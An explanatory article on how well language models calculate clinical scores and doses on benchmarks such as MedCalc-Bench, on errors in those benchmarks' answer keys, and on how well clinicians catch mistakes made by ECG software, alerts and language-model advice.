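Researchers from the US National Institutes of Health and five medical schools released MedCalc-Bench in 2024, and it became the most widely used test of how well language models apply clinical formulas to patient notes. Each question gives a note from a published case report and asks for one named score. The 55 calculators come from the "popular" list on MDCalc, a website for doctors. The test now has 1,100 questions, 20 for each calculator, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models. Answers to equations such as Cockcroft–Gault count as right if they are within 5% of the reference, but point scores must match exactly.

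*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) lists a score of 50.9% for GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time, when the prompt included a worked example. That score is out of date, but the benchmark still accepts answers within 5% of the correct value, which is too loose near a decision threshold. If a patient's eGFR is 19.5, an answer of 20.4 passes, although a result above 20 would stop a patient in the United States from accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant.

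A model can also reach a correct final answer despite a wrong step. Wang and colleagues removed 108 faulty or outdated questions and re-scored responses to the remaining 940 step by step. A second language model checked the formula, the inputs, the arithmetic and the final answer, and a response passed only if all four were right. The score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

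Hidden mistakes explain only part of the drop, because the researchers also tightened the tolerance. Under the new rule, an answer given to two decimal places had to be within 0.005 of the right value. For the 87-year-old man, an answer of 25.30 would pass the old rule but fail the new one, though no doctor would change a dose over the difference.

The results also differed by type of formula. On equations, a small model called Phi-4-mini improved from 2% to 68% when the researchers supplied the formula and had the model write Python code to calculate the result. On point scores, GPT-4o did worse with that method (51%) than with a worked example (62%). A worked example shows how to judge whether a patient's symptoms earn a point, which is harder than adding up the points.

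### Errors in the answer key

Krohn-Grimberghe's March 2026 audit compared the 55 programs behind the benchmark's reference answers with the original publications and found more than 20 errors. The program for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds up points for chronic illnesses, misspelled one entry as "liver_diease", so every patient with liver disease got zero points for it. A model that counted those points correctly would be marked wrong. As in SystmOne, the software treated a recorded diagnosis as absent without giving a warning.

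Other errors involved drug doses and kidney function. One program converted fentanyl patches into an equivalent dose of morphine with a factor of 0.13 instead of 2.4, which makes this powerful opioid look about 18 times weaker than it is. Another program used the women's constant, 0.7, for men in the 2021 kidney equation, which makes a man's result 26% too low if his creatinine is above 0.9.

The reference answers had a second weakness because language models helped to produce them. GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the inputs, and scripts did the calculations. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) checked the original 1,047 test answers in stages. Gemini 2.5 Pro first reviewed each answer five times, and it rejected 279 of the answers in at least four of their five reviews.

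Ye and colleagues then had the same model recompute every answer without seeing the original. In 887 cases the repeated runs agreed well enough to give a new answer. Of these, 220 differed from the old answer by more than 5%, and another 66 were "not computable". At least 27% of the original answers were therefore probably either wrong or given where no answer could be computed.

Three physicians settled 50 of the largest disagreements, one physician per case. They agreed with the original answer in 10 cases and with the new one in 37. Because the researchers picked these cases for their large disagreements, the 20% agreement rate is a poor estimate of how often physicians would agree with the original answers overall.

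One of the faulty questions concerned a man with diabetes whose blood was dangerously acidic. It asked for his anion gap, which is sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate and rises when certain acids build up. His was 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, which is high. The question wanted a version corrected for albumin, a blood protein, but the note contained no albumin value. GPT-4 had apparently taken his haemoglobin, 17.1 g/dL, for albumin:

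30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75

The arithmetic is right, but the result is medically meaningless. The correct response was to abstain, but the benchmark gave no credit for abstaining. Another question applied a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar to a woman whose blood sugar was dangerously low.

Faulty reference answers lower the scores of good models. Four leading models from February 2026, with web search and code, scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones. The new answers may inflate the scores slightly, since a language model produced most of those too and different models can make the same mistake in reading.

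Developers also train models on benchmark answers, which can pass the errors on to the models. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, one on the original answers and one on the team's own answers. On the 50 cases that the physicians had settled, the copy trained on the original answers averaged 38%, compared with 52% for the other. The benchmark's developers have since released corrected versions, and most later studies use one called MedCalc-Bench Verified.

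### Supplying the formula

Krohn-Grimberghe argues that a fair test should let the model look at the formula, because doctors don't memorise long scoring rules. He tried this with GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and its score on the 1,100 questions rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Detailed instructions on how to extract the inputs and do the calculation added only half a percentage point.

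The 51.9% may overstate what GLM-4.6V can do unaided, because the model had access to Python and may have used it. The next version, GLM-4.7, was tested on a quarter of the questions and scored 36.0% without the formula and 85.5% with it.

To estimate how high a score could go, Krohn-Grimberghe gave the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong to a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, which could also search the web and use tools. It solved 140. With the 902 that GLM-4.6V had already solved, the two models together answered 94.7% of the questions correctly. He attributed 29 of the remaining 58 failures to faulty reference answers or ambiguous questions, and counting those as correct raises the score to 97.4%.

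These figures are based on the assumption that the stronger model would also have solved all 902 questions the weaker one got right, which he did not test. If the stronger model failed 3% of them, the lower estimate would drop to about 92%.

Software developers can improve a model's results by adding the formula to the prompt. When a doctor pastes a note into a general chatbot and asks for a clinical score, the model may have to recall the formula from memory, so the lower results, measured without the formula supplied, are the relevant ones.

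The formulas supplied to a model need checking too. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 55 formula texts they had prepared for their own models. They found 28 wrong or incomplete, including 10 that could not reproduce the benchmark's answer, and reran their tests with corrected texts. They also flagged 16 of the 55 calculators over their version, use or coefficients. Current guidelines have replaced four of these 16, but the benchmark still scores the old result as correct.

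### Code instead of mental arithmetic

A model can leave the arithmetic to ordinary software by passing the inputs to a prewritten calculator or by writing a short program for each patient. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to write such programs.

Ocampo Osorio and colleagues compared these methods in September 2026, using two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model that anyone can run on their own computers. The 22 calculators they wrote by hand covered 440 of the 1,100 questions. The table shows the larger version's share of correct answers.

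| Method | The 440 covered questions | All 1,100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written calculator, correct inputs supplied | 100% | 40% (abstains on the rest) |
| Hand-written calculator, model extracts the inputs | 97.5% | 39% (abstains on the rest) |
| Model writes code, formula and inputs supplied | 98.6% | 90.5% |
| Model does the arithmetic, formula and inputs supplied | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| Model writes code from the note alone | 57.6% | 44.7% |

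The model scored 7 percentage points higher when it wrote code than when it did the arithmetic itself, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 14.6. For the smaller version of the model, the gap was 3 points and could be due to chance. Mistral-7B, another small model, did worse when it wrote code, so developers have to test the specific model they plan to use.

Code also introduces errors. Most of the remaining failures were unnecessary unit conversions or readings that were off by one row in tables that assign points to ranges of values. A program with either mistake still runs normally and prints a number.

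Scores fell most when the researchers removed both the formula and the inputs, which halved the score for written code. Because they removed both at once, the experiment can't show which mattered more. The model made mistakes with both formulas and inputs. In one case it used potassium in a formula that didn't call for it, and in another it mistook a heart rate for a breathing rate.

The hand-written calculators' perfect score is weaker evidence than 440 separate successes would be, because it covers only 22 programs, each tested on 20 patients, and the researchers had audited those programs against the benchmark's answers. The programs all use laboratory values, body measurements or dates, and none computes a point score, the type of calculation whose inputs take the most judgment to extract.

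### Nearly all inputs right, one answer in eight wrong

In October 2026, Zhong and colleagues reported a system that covers all 55 calculators. For each calculator, GPT-5.5 looks up the rules and writes a program once that the system reuses for every patient. It tests the program on eight example patients and has up to four rounds to repair it. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, reads each new note and fills in a form with the inputs, and the program does the calculation.

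The system extracted 97.47% of inputs correctly but got only 86.73% of answers right. Simple multiplication seems to explain the gap. The 55 calculators need 328 inputs in total, or about six each, and the chance of getting six in a row right is

0.9747⁶ ≈ 0.86

The match is largely a coincidence. Zhong and colleagues examined all 146 wrong answers and found a wrong input in only 80. In the other 66, every input was right, and the error was in the generated program or the form of its answer.

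If extraction errors were independent, about 157 of the 1,100 cases would contain at least one. Fewer cases than that fail because of extraction, since some wrong inputs don't change the answer and errors probably cluster in difficult notes. A developer who trusted this estimate would work only on extraction and leave nearly half of the failures unfixed.

One extraction error involved the HEART score, which grades the risk of a serious heart problem in patients with chest pain. The note listed diabetes, high blood pressure and the cholesterol-lowering drug atorvastatin. The reference answer counts the drug as evidence of high cholesterol, which makes three risk factors and a total score of 5. Qwen3-8B counted two risk factors and produced a total of 4.

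The model was not clearly wrong clinically. Doctors also prescribe statins to people whose overall risk is high, whatever their cholesterol. Both scores usually count as moderate risk, so the difference probably would not have changed the patient's care.

A programming error was more serious. To convert a dose of one steroid into another, the generated program searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the program treated it as cortisone, a weaker drug. It converted 162.9 mg of hydrocortisone into 4.89 mg of dexamethasone instead of 6.03 mg, 19% too little. The program would make the same error for every patient whose note uses the name "hydrocortisone".

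The eight test patients had not exposed this fault. Eight successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31%, and the researchers chose the patients at random, without making sure they covered every drug or every branch of the program. Testing each drug name once would have found the fault.

Without the looked-up rules and the repairs, the score fell to 73.3%. It fell to 69.5% when Qwen3-8B had to produce the answer itself, even after special training. Zhong and colleagues also cite a score of 86.24% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic that used Python but no special set of calculators. That score is effectively tied with the full system's. These comparisons don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better, although errors in the benchmark limit how much of the improvement a score can show.

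### Choosing the calculator and finding the data

MedCalc-Bench names the calculator to use and supplies a tidy patient note. Hospital doctors more often start with a goal, such as deciding whether a patient with an irregular heartbeat needs a drug to prevent blood clots. That decision calls for one score for stroke risk and another for bleeding risk.

*MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test with 2,268 cases and 77 calculators. The researchers' own system, using the best of six models, got 80.2% of scores right when the question named a single calculator, but 59.5% when the question stated only the goal and the case needed several calculators.

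When the system was told which single calculator to use, nearly all its errors were in the inputs, but when it had to identify several calculators itself, about four in five errors involved a calculator it had missed or shouldn't have used.

Mistakes were also more common with calculators that needed more inputs. Scores were right 68.9% of the time for calculators with up to three inputs, 54.0% for those with four to seven, and 42.8% for those with more than seven. The notes were still cleaner than real ones, with few of the spelling mistakes, odd abbreviations and scanning errors that are common in hospital records.

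In *MedMCP-Calc*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced the note with a database of patient records, which the model must search to complete 118 tasks. They built the database from real anonymised hospital data and added artificial records. In one task, the model must assess a patient with chest pain for overall severity, the risk of a heart attack and the risk that a scan's contrast dye would harm the kidneys. It has to work out that this requires NEWS2 and three other scores, find the values and calculate the scores.

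Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 23 models. It chose 66.7% of the required calculators and found 71.1% of the required data, but only 33.9% of its results were correct. GPT-5 had the third-highest share of correct results, at 26.7%.

The models could search the web for the formulas and run Python, but most rarely did either. Claude Opus 4.5 ran Python about four times per task and searched the web in fewer than one task in ten. GPT-5 ran Python about six times per 100 tasks. Most of the models therefore recalled the formulas from memory and did the arithmetic without running code, which is roughly how models got the low scores on MedCalc-Bench.

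Training can change that habit, but it isn't enough to make the results reliable. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to look up formulas and use code for every calculation. The share of required data it found rose from 9% to 71%, but the share of correct results rose only from 3% to 15%.

People also find it hard to choose the right calculator. In *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a medical student and a first-year resident each answered 100 multiple-choice questions about which calculator suited a patient. One got 90% and the other 69%, while OpenAI's o1, the best of nine models, got 66%. The two trainees gave the same answer to only 69 of the questions, and some of the answers marked wrong were reasonable alternatives. All nine models are now old, so the comparison is better evidence that the task is hard than of how current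 models compare with people.

Results from real hospital records are more favourable for systems in which a language model extracts the data and ordinary software computes the score. In *Development of an LLM Pipeline Exceeding Physician-documented Cardiovascular Risk Scores*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested such a system on past records from a specialised heart centre. Measured against experts' scores, the system's typical error was 0.89, compared with 5.81 for language models working alone. Its scores also agreed with the experts' more closely than those the patients' own doctors had recorded.

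### From a score to a dose

Nearly all of these tests check only the number the model calculates. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) is an exception. It uses written patient descriptions to test separately whether a model can extract the data, compute the score and apply the guideline's thresholds to assign a risk category. A model could do the first two correctly and still assign the wrong category.

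Dose conversions show how much depends on the last step. Doctors convert opioids into an equivalent dose of morphine to judge the danger of an overdose. For methadone above 60 mg a day, older US guidance multiplied the dose by 12. The current guidance multiplies it by 4.7 and warns that the conversion becomes unreliable at higher doses. For a patient who takes 80 mg a day:

80 × 12 = 960 mg of morphine

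80 × 4.7 = 376 mg of morphine

Ye and colleagues point out that some US states still publish the older rule, so a model could find either answer in an official source. The larger figure is more dangerous if a doctor uses it to switch the patient from methadone to morphine, because the patient would receive more than twice as much morphine as with the smaller figure. A system that reports 376 without the warning gives the right number but omits the information the doctor most needs.

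Two correct scores can also support conflicting decisions. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a patient scores 6 for stroke risk, which favours giving a drug to prevent clots, and 3 for bleeding risk, which is a reason for caution. The system gets full marks for calculating both scores, but the decision depends on factors such as whether the patient falls often or has bled before, and on which risk the patient fears more.

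### Verified calculators first

Ocampo Osorio and colleagues recommend a verified calculator wherever one exists, generated code where none does, and abstention where neither is trustworthy.

There is a strong case for verified calculators, because software checked against the published formula makes no arithmetic slips and gives the same answer every time. But it can still give a wrong result if its inputs are wrong, and for point scores the error rate would probably be higher than the 2.5% found in testing. In Zhong and colleagues' system, four of the calculators with the most errors were point scores, and wrong inputs caused most of those errors.

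Generated code deserves much less trust. Figures from Ocampo Osorio and colleagues imply that, given the correct formula and inputs, the larger model's code was right for about 85% of the 660 questions that the hand-written calculators didn't cover. When the model had only the note, the share was about 36%. A newer model would do better, but a formula without a verified calculator is likely to be rare, and models reproduce rare formulas less accurately.

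For treatment decisions, a system that writes its code once and reuses it seems clearly better than one that writes new code for each patient, provided that someone reviews the stored program. A pharmacist or programmer can review it and run reference cases and boundary tests before it is used, which makes it a verified calculator. Without that review, a stored program can repeat one error for thousands of patients, as the steroid converter would have done. When the system writes new code each time, the errors vary from patient to patient, and nobody can test the program before it is used.

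Abstention is the weakest part of the plan, because a model often gives a wrong answer without declining or causing the software to crash. When the larger Qwen model wrote code, it failed to produce a valid answer in 0.7% of cases and produced a wrong one in 8.8%. When it did the arithmetic itself, it answered every question and got 16.5% wrong.

Zhao and colleagues' software uses fixed checks to confirm that every input is present, has the right type and unit, and is one of the permitted options. It then compares each input with the text of the note. If a check fails, the system has to stop and extract the value again. Without this stage, the score for cases with several calculators fell from 59.5% to 53.4%.

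The haemoglobin value that GPT-4 mistook for albumin would have passed most of these checks, because it was a number in g/dL and the form was complete. A limit on plausible values would have caught the error, because no one has an albumin of 17.1 g/dL. But in a severely anaemic patient with a haemoglobin of 4.5 g/dL, the same mix-up would give a normal albumin value, and only a comparison with the original sentence would reveal it.

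Such a system would be less useful if it abstained often, but perhaps only slightly. Zhu and colleagues counted 1,173 different calculators on three medical websites. That is far more than a hospital could verify, but most wards probably use only a few of them regularly. For the rest, a clinician can enter the values on one of those websites.

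## Clinicians as calculators and as checkers of machines

Clinicians can also make mistakes when they type values into a web calculator or add up a score on paper. Hospitals depend on them to do the calculations that software doesn't do and to notice when the software is wrong.

### How often staff miscalculate

Adding up an early-warning score is simple, but staff often get it wrong. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a review, cites a study by Kolic and colleagues in which staff got the score on NEWS, the predecessor of NEWS2, wrong for 18.9% of patients. The review also cites a simulation in which only 11% of nurses trained in a similar score calculated it correctly. Those nurses did measure the breathing rate about twice as often as untrained ones (53% against 25%), so the training may have improved their care even if it didn't improve their scoring.

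Software removes this kind of error. *AutoPEWS* describes a hospital where nurses calculated a children's early-warning score by hand and typed in the total. Audits showed the total often didn't match the vital signs in the same record. The hospital then had the record system do the calculation, which made the scores more accurate and no worse at predicting which children would deteriorate.

However, collecting the inputs automatically can change what a score means. SAPS II, which estimates an intensive care patient's risk of death, uses the worst values from the first 24 hours. If a nurse charts blood pressure every hour and the monitor stores it every minute, the monitor will record a brief drop between the nurse's readings, and the patient will get more points. *Critical Care Nurses Inadequately Assess SAPS II Scores of Very Ill Patients* warns that developers calibrated such scores on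 values collected by hand, so computer extraction may distort the predicted risk.

Human errors also complicate tests of the software. *Validation of Computerized Automatic Calculation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score* (Harrison, Yadav and colleagues, 2013) checked a program's organ failure scores against manual chart review. The researchers had to examine the disagreements before a second round of testing, because a mismatch could be the reviewer's fault.

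Dose errors can do more damage than a wrong score. Children need doses matched to their weight, and a misplaced decimal point changes a dose tenfold. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* gives the example of adrenaline, which comes in two strengths. The dose is 0.1 mL per kg of the weak solution into a vein, or 0.01 mL per kg of the strong one into a muscle. The weak solution contains 0.1 mg per mL and the strong one 1 mg per mL, so either way a 12 kg child gets 0.12 mg. If someone draws up the strong solution in the volume meant for the weak one:

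12 × 0.1 mL × 1 mg/mL = 1.2 mg

That is ten times the right dose, and the syringe contains the usual 1.2 mL. The same article cites a British review of 81 medication incidents from 1993 to 2000, which involved at least 1,144 children and at least 29 deaths. The most common error was a wrong dose.

People can calculate very badly under pressure. *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to Drug Delivery* reports a randomised trial of simulated resuscitations in which nurses who prepared dopamine or norepinephrine by conventional methods made errors in 14 of 20 doses. The largest overdose was more than 50 times the prescribed dose, and two of the miscalculated doses came out right by chance. With an app that did the calculation, none of 20 doses was wrong. That result is still compatible with a true error rate of 14%, a fifth of the rate without the app.

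A calculator prevents only some preparation errors. In *Medication errors in neonatal intensive care units*, staff described 24 errors in preparing or storing drugs, and only 3 were miscalculations. Others involved the wrong diluent, poor labelling or ignored guidelines. Staff recalled these errors in interviews, so the proportions are rough.

### Formulas compared with clinical judgment

A clinician can also skip the formula and judge the case as a whole. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared people's predictions with those of formulas, for outcomes such as how patients would respond to treatment. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the people.

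Later reviews supported his conclusion. Dawes, Faust and Meehl drew on nearly 100 studies in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally well, so the advantage of formulas is real but not large.

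Consistency is probably a big part of a formula's advantage over a doctor's judgment. A formula gives the same weight to the same blood pressure every time, while a doctor's weighting varies with fatigue and the last few patients they saw. Doctors also differ from one another. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians between them chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for each complex case. Several of those may have been reasonable, but a patient's treatment would have depended heavily on which doctor was on duty.

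Meehl accepted that people should overrule a formula when they know a decisive fact that it leaves out. In his example, a formula correctly predicts from a man's habits that he goes to the cinema every Friday, but this week he has broken his leg. Similarly, a patient with weeks to live may have a ten-year heart risk of 25%, but a statin will do nothing for him, and QRISK2 has no field for his prognosis.

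Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought clinicians see too many exceptions to formulas. When people are free to depart from a formula, they tend to do so wrongly more often than rightly. Doctors may make the same mistake with language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial with 50 physicians, access to a model did not significantly improve their diagnoses compared with conventional resources, although the model did well on its own.

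### Doctors who see a wrong ECG reading

ECG machines have printed automatic diagnoses for decades, so they offer some of the best evidence on whether doctors catch a computer's mistakes. In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) had 30 junior hospital doctors read ten ECGs, some with the computer's reading and some without. The doctors' accuracy rose from 53% to 68% when they saw a correct reading and fell from 57% to 48% when they saw an incorrect one, though the fall could be due to chance.

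The effect on the particular mistake was much clearer. Doctors made the same mistake as the computer 68% of the time when they saw its wrong finding and 35% of the time when they didn't. People also tend to misread the ECGs that software misreads, so the two checks aren't independent.

A wrong computer reading can influence treatment even when the doctor interprets the ECG correctly. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) describes an experiment in which 105 junior doctors read one ECG, some with a false computer report of acute ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle). The report did not significantly change how they read the ECG. But 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to reopen the heart's arteries, compared with 10% of the others, a harm that a hospital would have missed if it had audited only the doctors'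 ECG readings.

The pattern also appears in ordinary practice. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 Swedish primary care patients whom ECG software had diagnosed with one of these two irregular rhythms. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 of them. Their doctors corrected 53 of these errors and missed 36, and 12 patients received blood thinners they didn't need.

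The benefit of catching 60% of a program's errors has to be weighed against the correct results that clinicians wrongly change. Suppose a program is right for 950 of 1,000 patients. Clinicians who catch 60% of its 50 errors correct the results of 30 patients. If they also override 4% of the correct results, they introduce 38 new errors, so the check leaves eight more patients with wrong results than the program alone would have.

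### Wrong advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which might make their errors more persuasive than errors printed on an ECG. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

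Physicians who received only unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8 to 20). If the whole drop came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The effect may be larger among physicians who read the advice, because only about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. It also had no untrained group. The training may have helped, but trained physicians still scored lower when their advice included errors.

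Experience also helps, but it isn't enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms after seeing suggested grades that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
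| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In both experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The results could therefore overstate the harm per case. They could also understate it, because people who encounter an error only once a month have less reason to stay alert.

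Other recent studies used models' own errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer 16 questions each, first unaided and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83% with the model. But when a physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician switched to the wrong answer about 35% of the time.

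Citations made this much worse. Physicians who were already right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when the model's answer had no citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. Citations also made physicians more willing to accept correct advice (77% with a citation, 34% without), which suggests they took a citation as a sign of quality without checking whether it supported the answer.

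Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that listens to the consultation and displays possible diagnoses. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 simulated consultations on difficult cases. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they saw its suggestion and 39% of the time if they didn't. That difference could be due to chance, and, as with the ECGs, many doctors made the same mistake without being prompted. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

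Clinicians miss some kinds of AI error more often than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that randomised 153 children leaving an emergency department. For one group, doctors assembled the discharge documents from templates. For the other, a language model wrote a draft that a doctor checked. The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts in the final analysis. They removed 18 of 22 statements that the child's record didn't support, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

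A doctor who has just seen the child can easily notice an invented symptom, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation can be harder to spot because it may still make sense. Reviewers rated none of the errors left in the final records as having serious consequences. With only 58 drafts, however, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 5%.

Checking can also remove good material. In a South Korean study of emergency discharge notes, summarised by JUCM, a magazine for urgent care clinicians, doctor-edited notes scored slightly lower for completeness than the model's unedited drafts (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5).

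### What a checker needs

These experiments gave participants a quiet room and a case to concentrate on. Even so, physicians in the sepsis experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case. In the Spanish simulation, the assistant made consultations about 11% longer, and a busy clinic may not have that time. Yesil's *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (2026), a report on an emergency department trial, attributes a decline in AI use over the shift to exhaustion.

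Clinicians also need something to check a machine's output against. A doctor who receives an ECG diagnosis can compare it with the trace, but a nurse who doubts an oximeter reading needs an independent measurement, such as a blood sample. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research showing that people defer to an algorithm more as its output gets harder to verify, so trust can be highest when it's least justified.

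A display of a clinical score should name the formula and show each input with its time, unit and points. A nurse who sees only "NEWS2: 4" can't tell whether the software used yesterday's temperature. US regulators also consider whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. But showing the inputs helps only if someone reads them, and the wrong entries in SystmOne's QRISK2 form went uncorrected for seven years.

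It is less clear whether explanations of the model's reasoning help clinicians. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomised 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis.

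The figures in Spitzer and colleagues' study give little support to their conclusion that the reasoning helped doctors identify the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a bare diagnosis. The benefit probably came mostly from doctors accepting good advice more readily. GPT-4 also got one more case right when it reasoned step by step, which could account for up to 5 points of the 7-point advantage, although the reasoning still came out ahead after adjustment for this.

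The third format, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, did worst. When both the first diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed that diagnosis 80% of the time. A list of alternatives is supposed to encourage an open mind, so hospitals shouldn't choose a display by intuition.

### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

People stop checking alerts that are usually false. In the evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, about 7% of hospital stays involved sepsis, and only about one in eight patients flagged by an alert had it. A nurse who dismisses every alert without looking will be right about seven times in eight, and being right that often strongly encourages the nurse to keep ignoring them.

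In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, most of the clinicians interviewed distrusted automatic ECG readings. One recalled that the first thing students learn about reading an ECG is to ignore the computer. Doing so protects patients from wrong readings but also discards correct ones, which raised accuracy by 15 percentage points in Tsai's experiment.

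An alert system with fewer false alarms has had better results. TREWS is a narrow model trained to detect sepsis, used at five hospitals around Baltimore and Washington. Henry, Adams and colleagues reported in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (2022) that it identified 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those, so they kept evaluating alerts even though they dismissed most of them.

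A companion paper, *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (2022), by Adams, Henry and colleagues, covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. The death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were but did not randomise them. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the diagnosis is obvious or the ward is well staffed, and either could improve survival without the software.

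### Approving, intervening and auditing

Hospitals can supervise a machine in several ways, and they fail differently.

| Form of supervision | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve each action | a doctor signs every automatic ECG reading | the doctor may share the machine's mistake or stop looking closely |
| Step in on exceptions | a nurse responds to a sepsis alert | a fault that triggers no alert goes unnoticed |
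| Audit a sample | a laboratory reviews last month's results | patients may come to harm before the audit |

The most familiar check is for a clinician to approve each action. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* analysed 159,630 ECGs and found that physicians changed about 30% of the automatic readings, so they were not simply accepting them all. Physicians with under 15 years of experience changed 25%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 42%, and those with over 36 years changed 28%. The study can't show how many changes were improvements. Approval also takes time, and some machines act too often for a clinician to approve every action. An insulin controller that revises the dose every 8 to 12 minutes makes 120 to 180 decisions a day, many of them while the patient is asleep.

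In other cases, decisions must be made too quickly for a person to approve them, or for the approval to mean much, as when a bystander presses a defibrillator's shock button without being able to interpret the heart rhythm. The practical choice is then supervision by exception, where a person steps in only when the machine signals a problem. This misses faults that the machine can't detect, such as a steady offset in a glucose sensor.

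Audits can find those silent faults. A random sample of 300 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one error if the fault affects 1% of cases (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but only a 26% chance if it affects 1 in 1,000. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises the error, and a doctor auditing discharge summaries might miss the same wrong abbreviations that the signing doctor missed. Auditors should therefore compare the machine's unedited output with both the source record and the final version, much as Yesil recommends.

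Software can check a much larger sample. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* describes language models that were trained on 1,876 summaries graded by clinicians and then graded 107,000 more. Their grades revealed trends that the usual samples had been too small to show. The models also make errors, but errors that stay constant over time matter less when the aim is to detect a change.

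Voluntary complaints are a poor substitute for audits. A European university hospital gave its staff a language model assistant, first in a pilot with 28 physicians and then hospital-wide, with 1,028 users. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) reports that feedback fell after the pilot, although far more people were using the assistant. A hospital that counted complaints might have concluded that the assistant was improving.

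Hospitals can combine these forms of checking and keep the strictest for the decisions that are hardest to reverse. *Evaluating human–large language model interaction in clinical prediction rule calculation* (Narang, Devisetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a range of arrangements for software that extracts data for clinical rules, from autonomous extraction to consensus between people and the model. For example, a hospital could let a program file routine NEWS2 scores without approval, have a nurse confirm any score one point below a treatment threshold, and audit a few hundred of the rest each month.

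### Loss of skill

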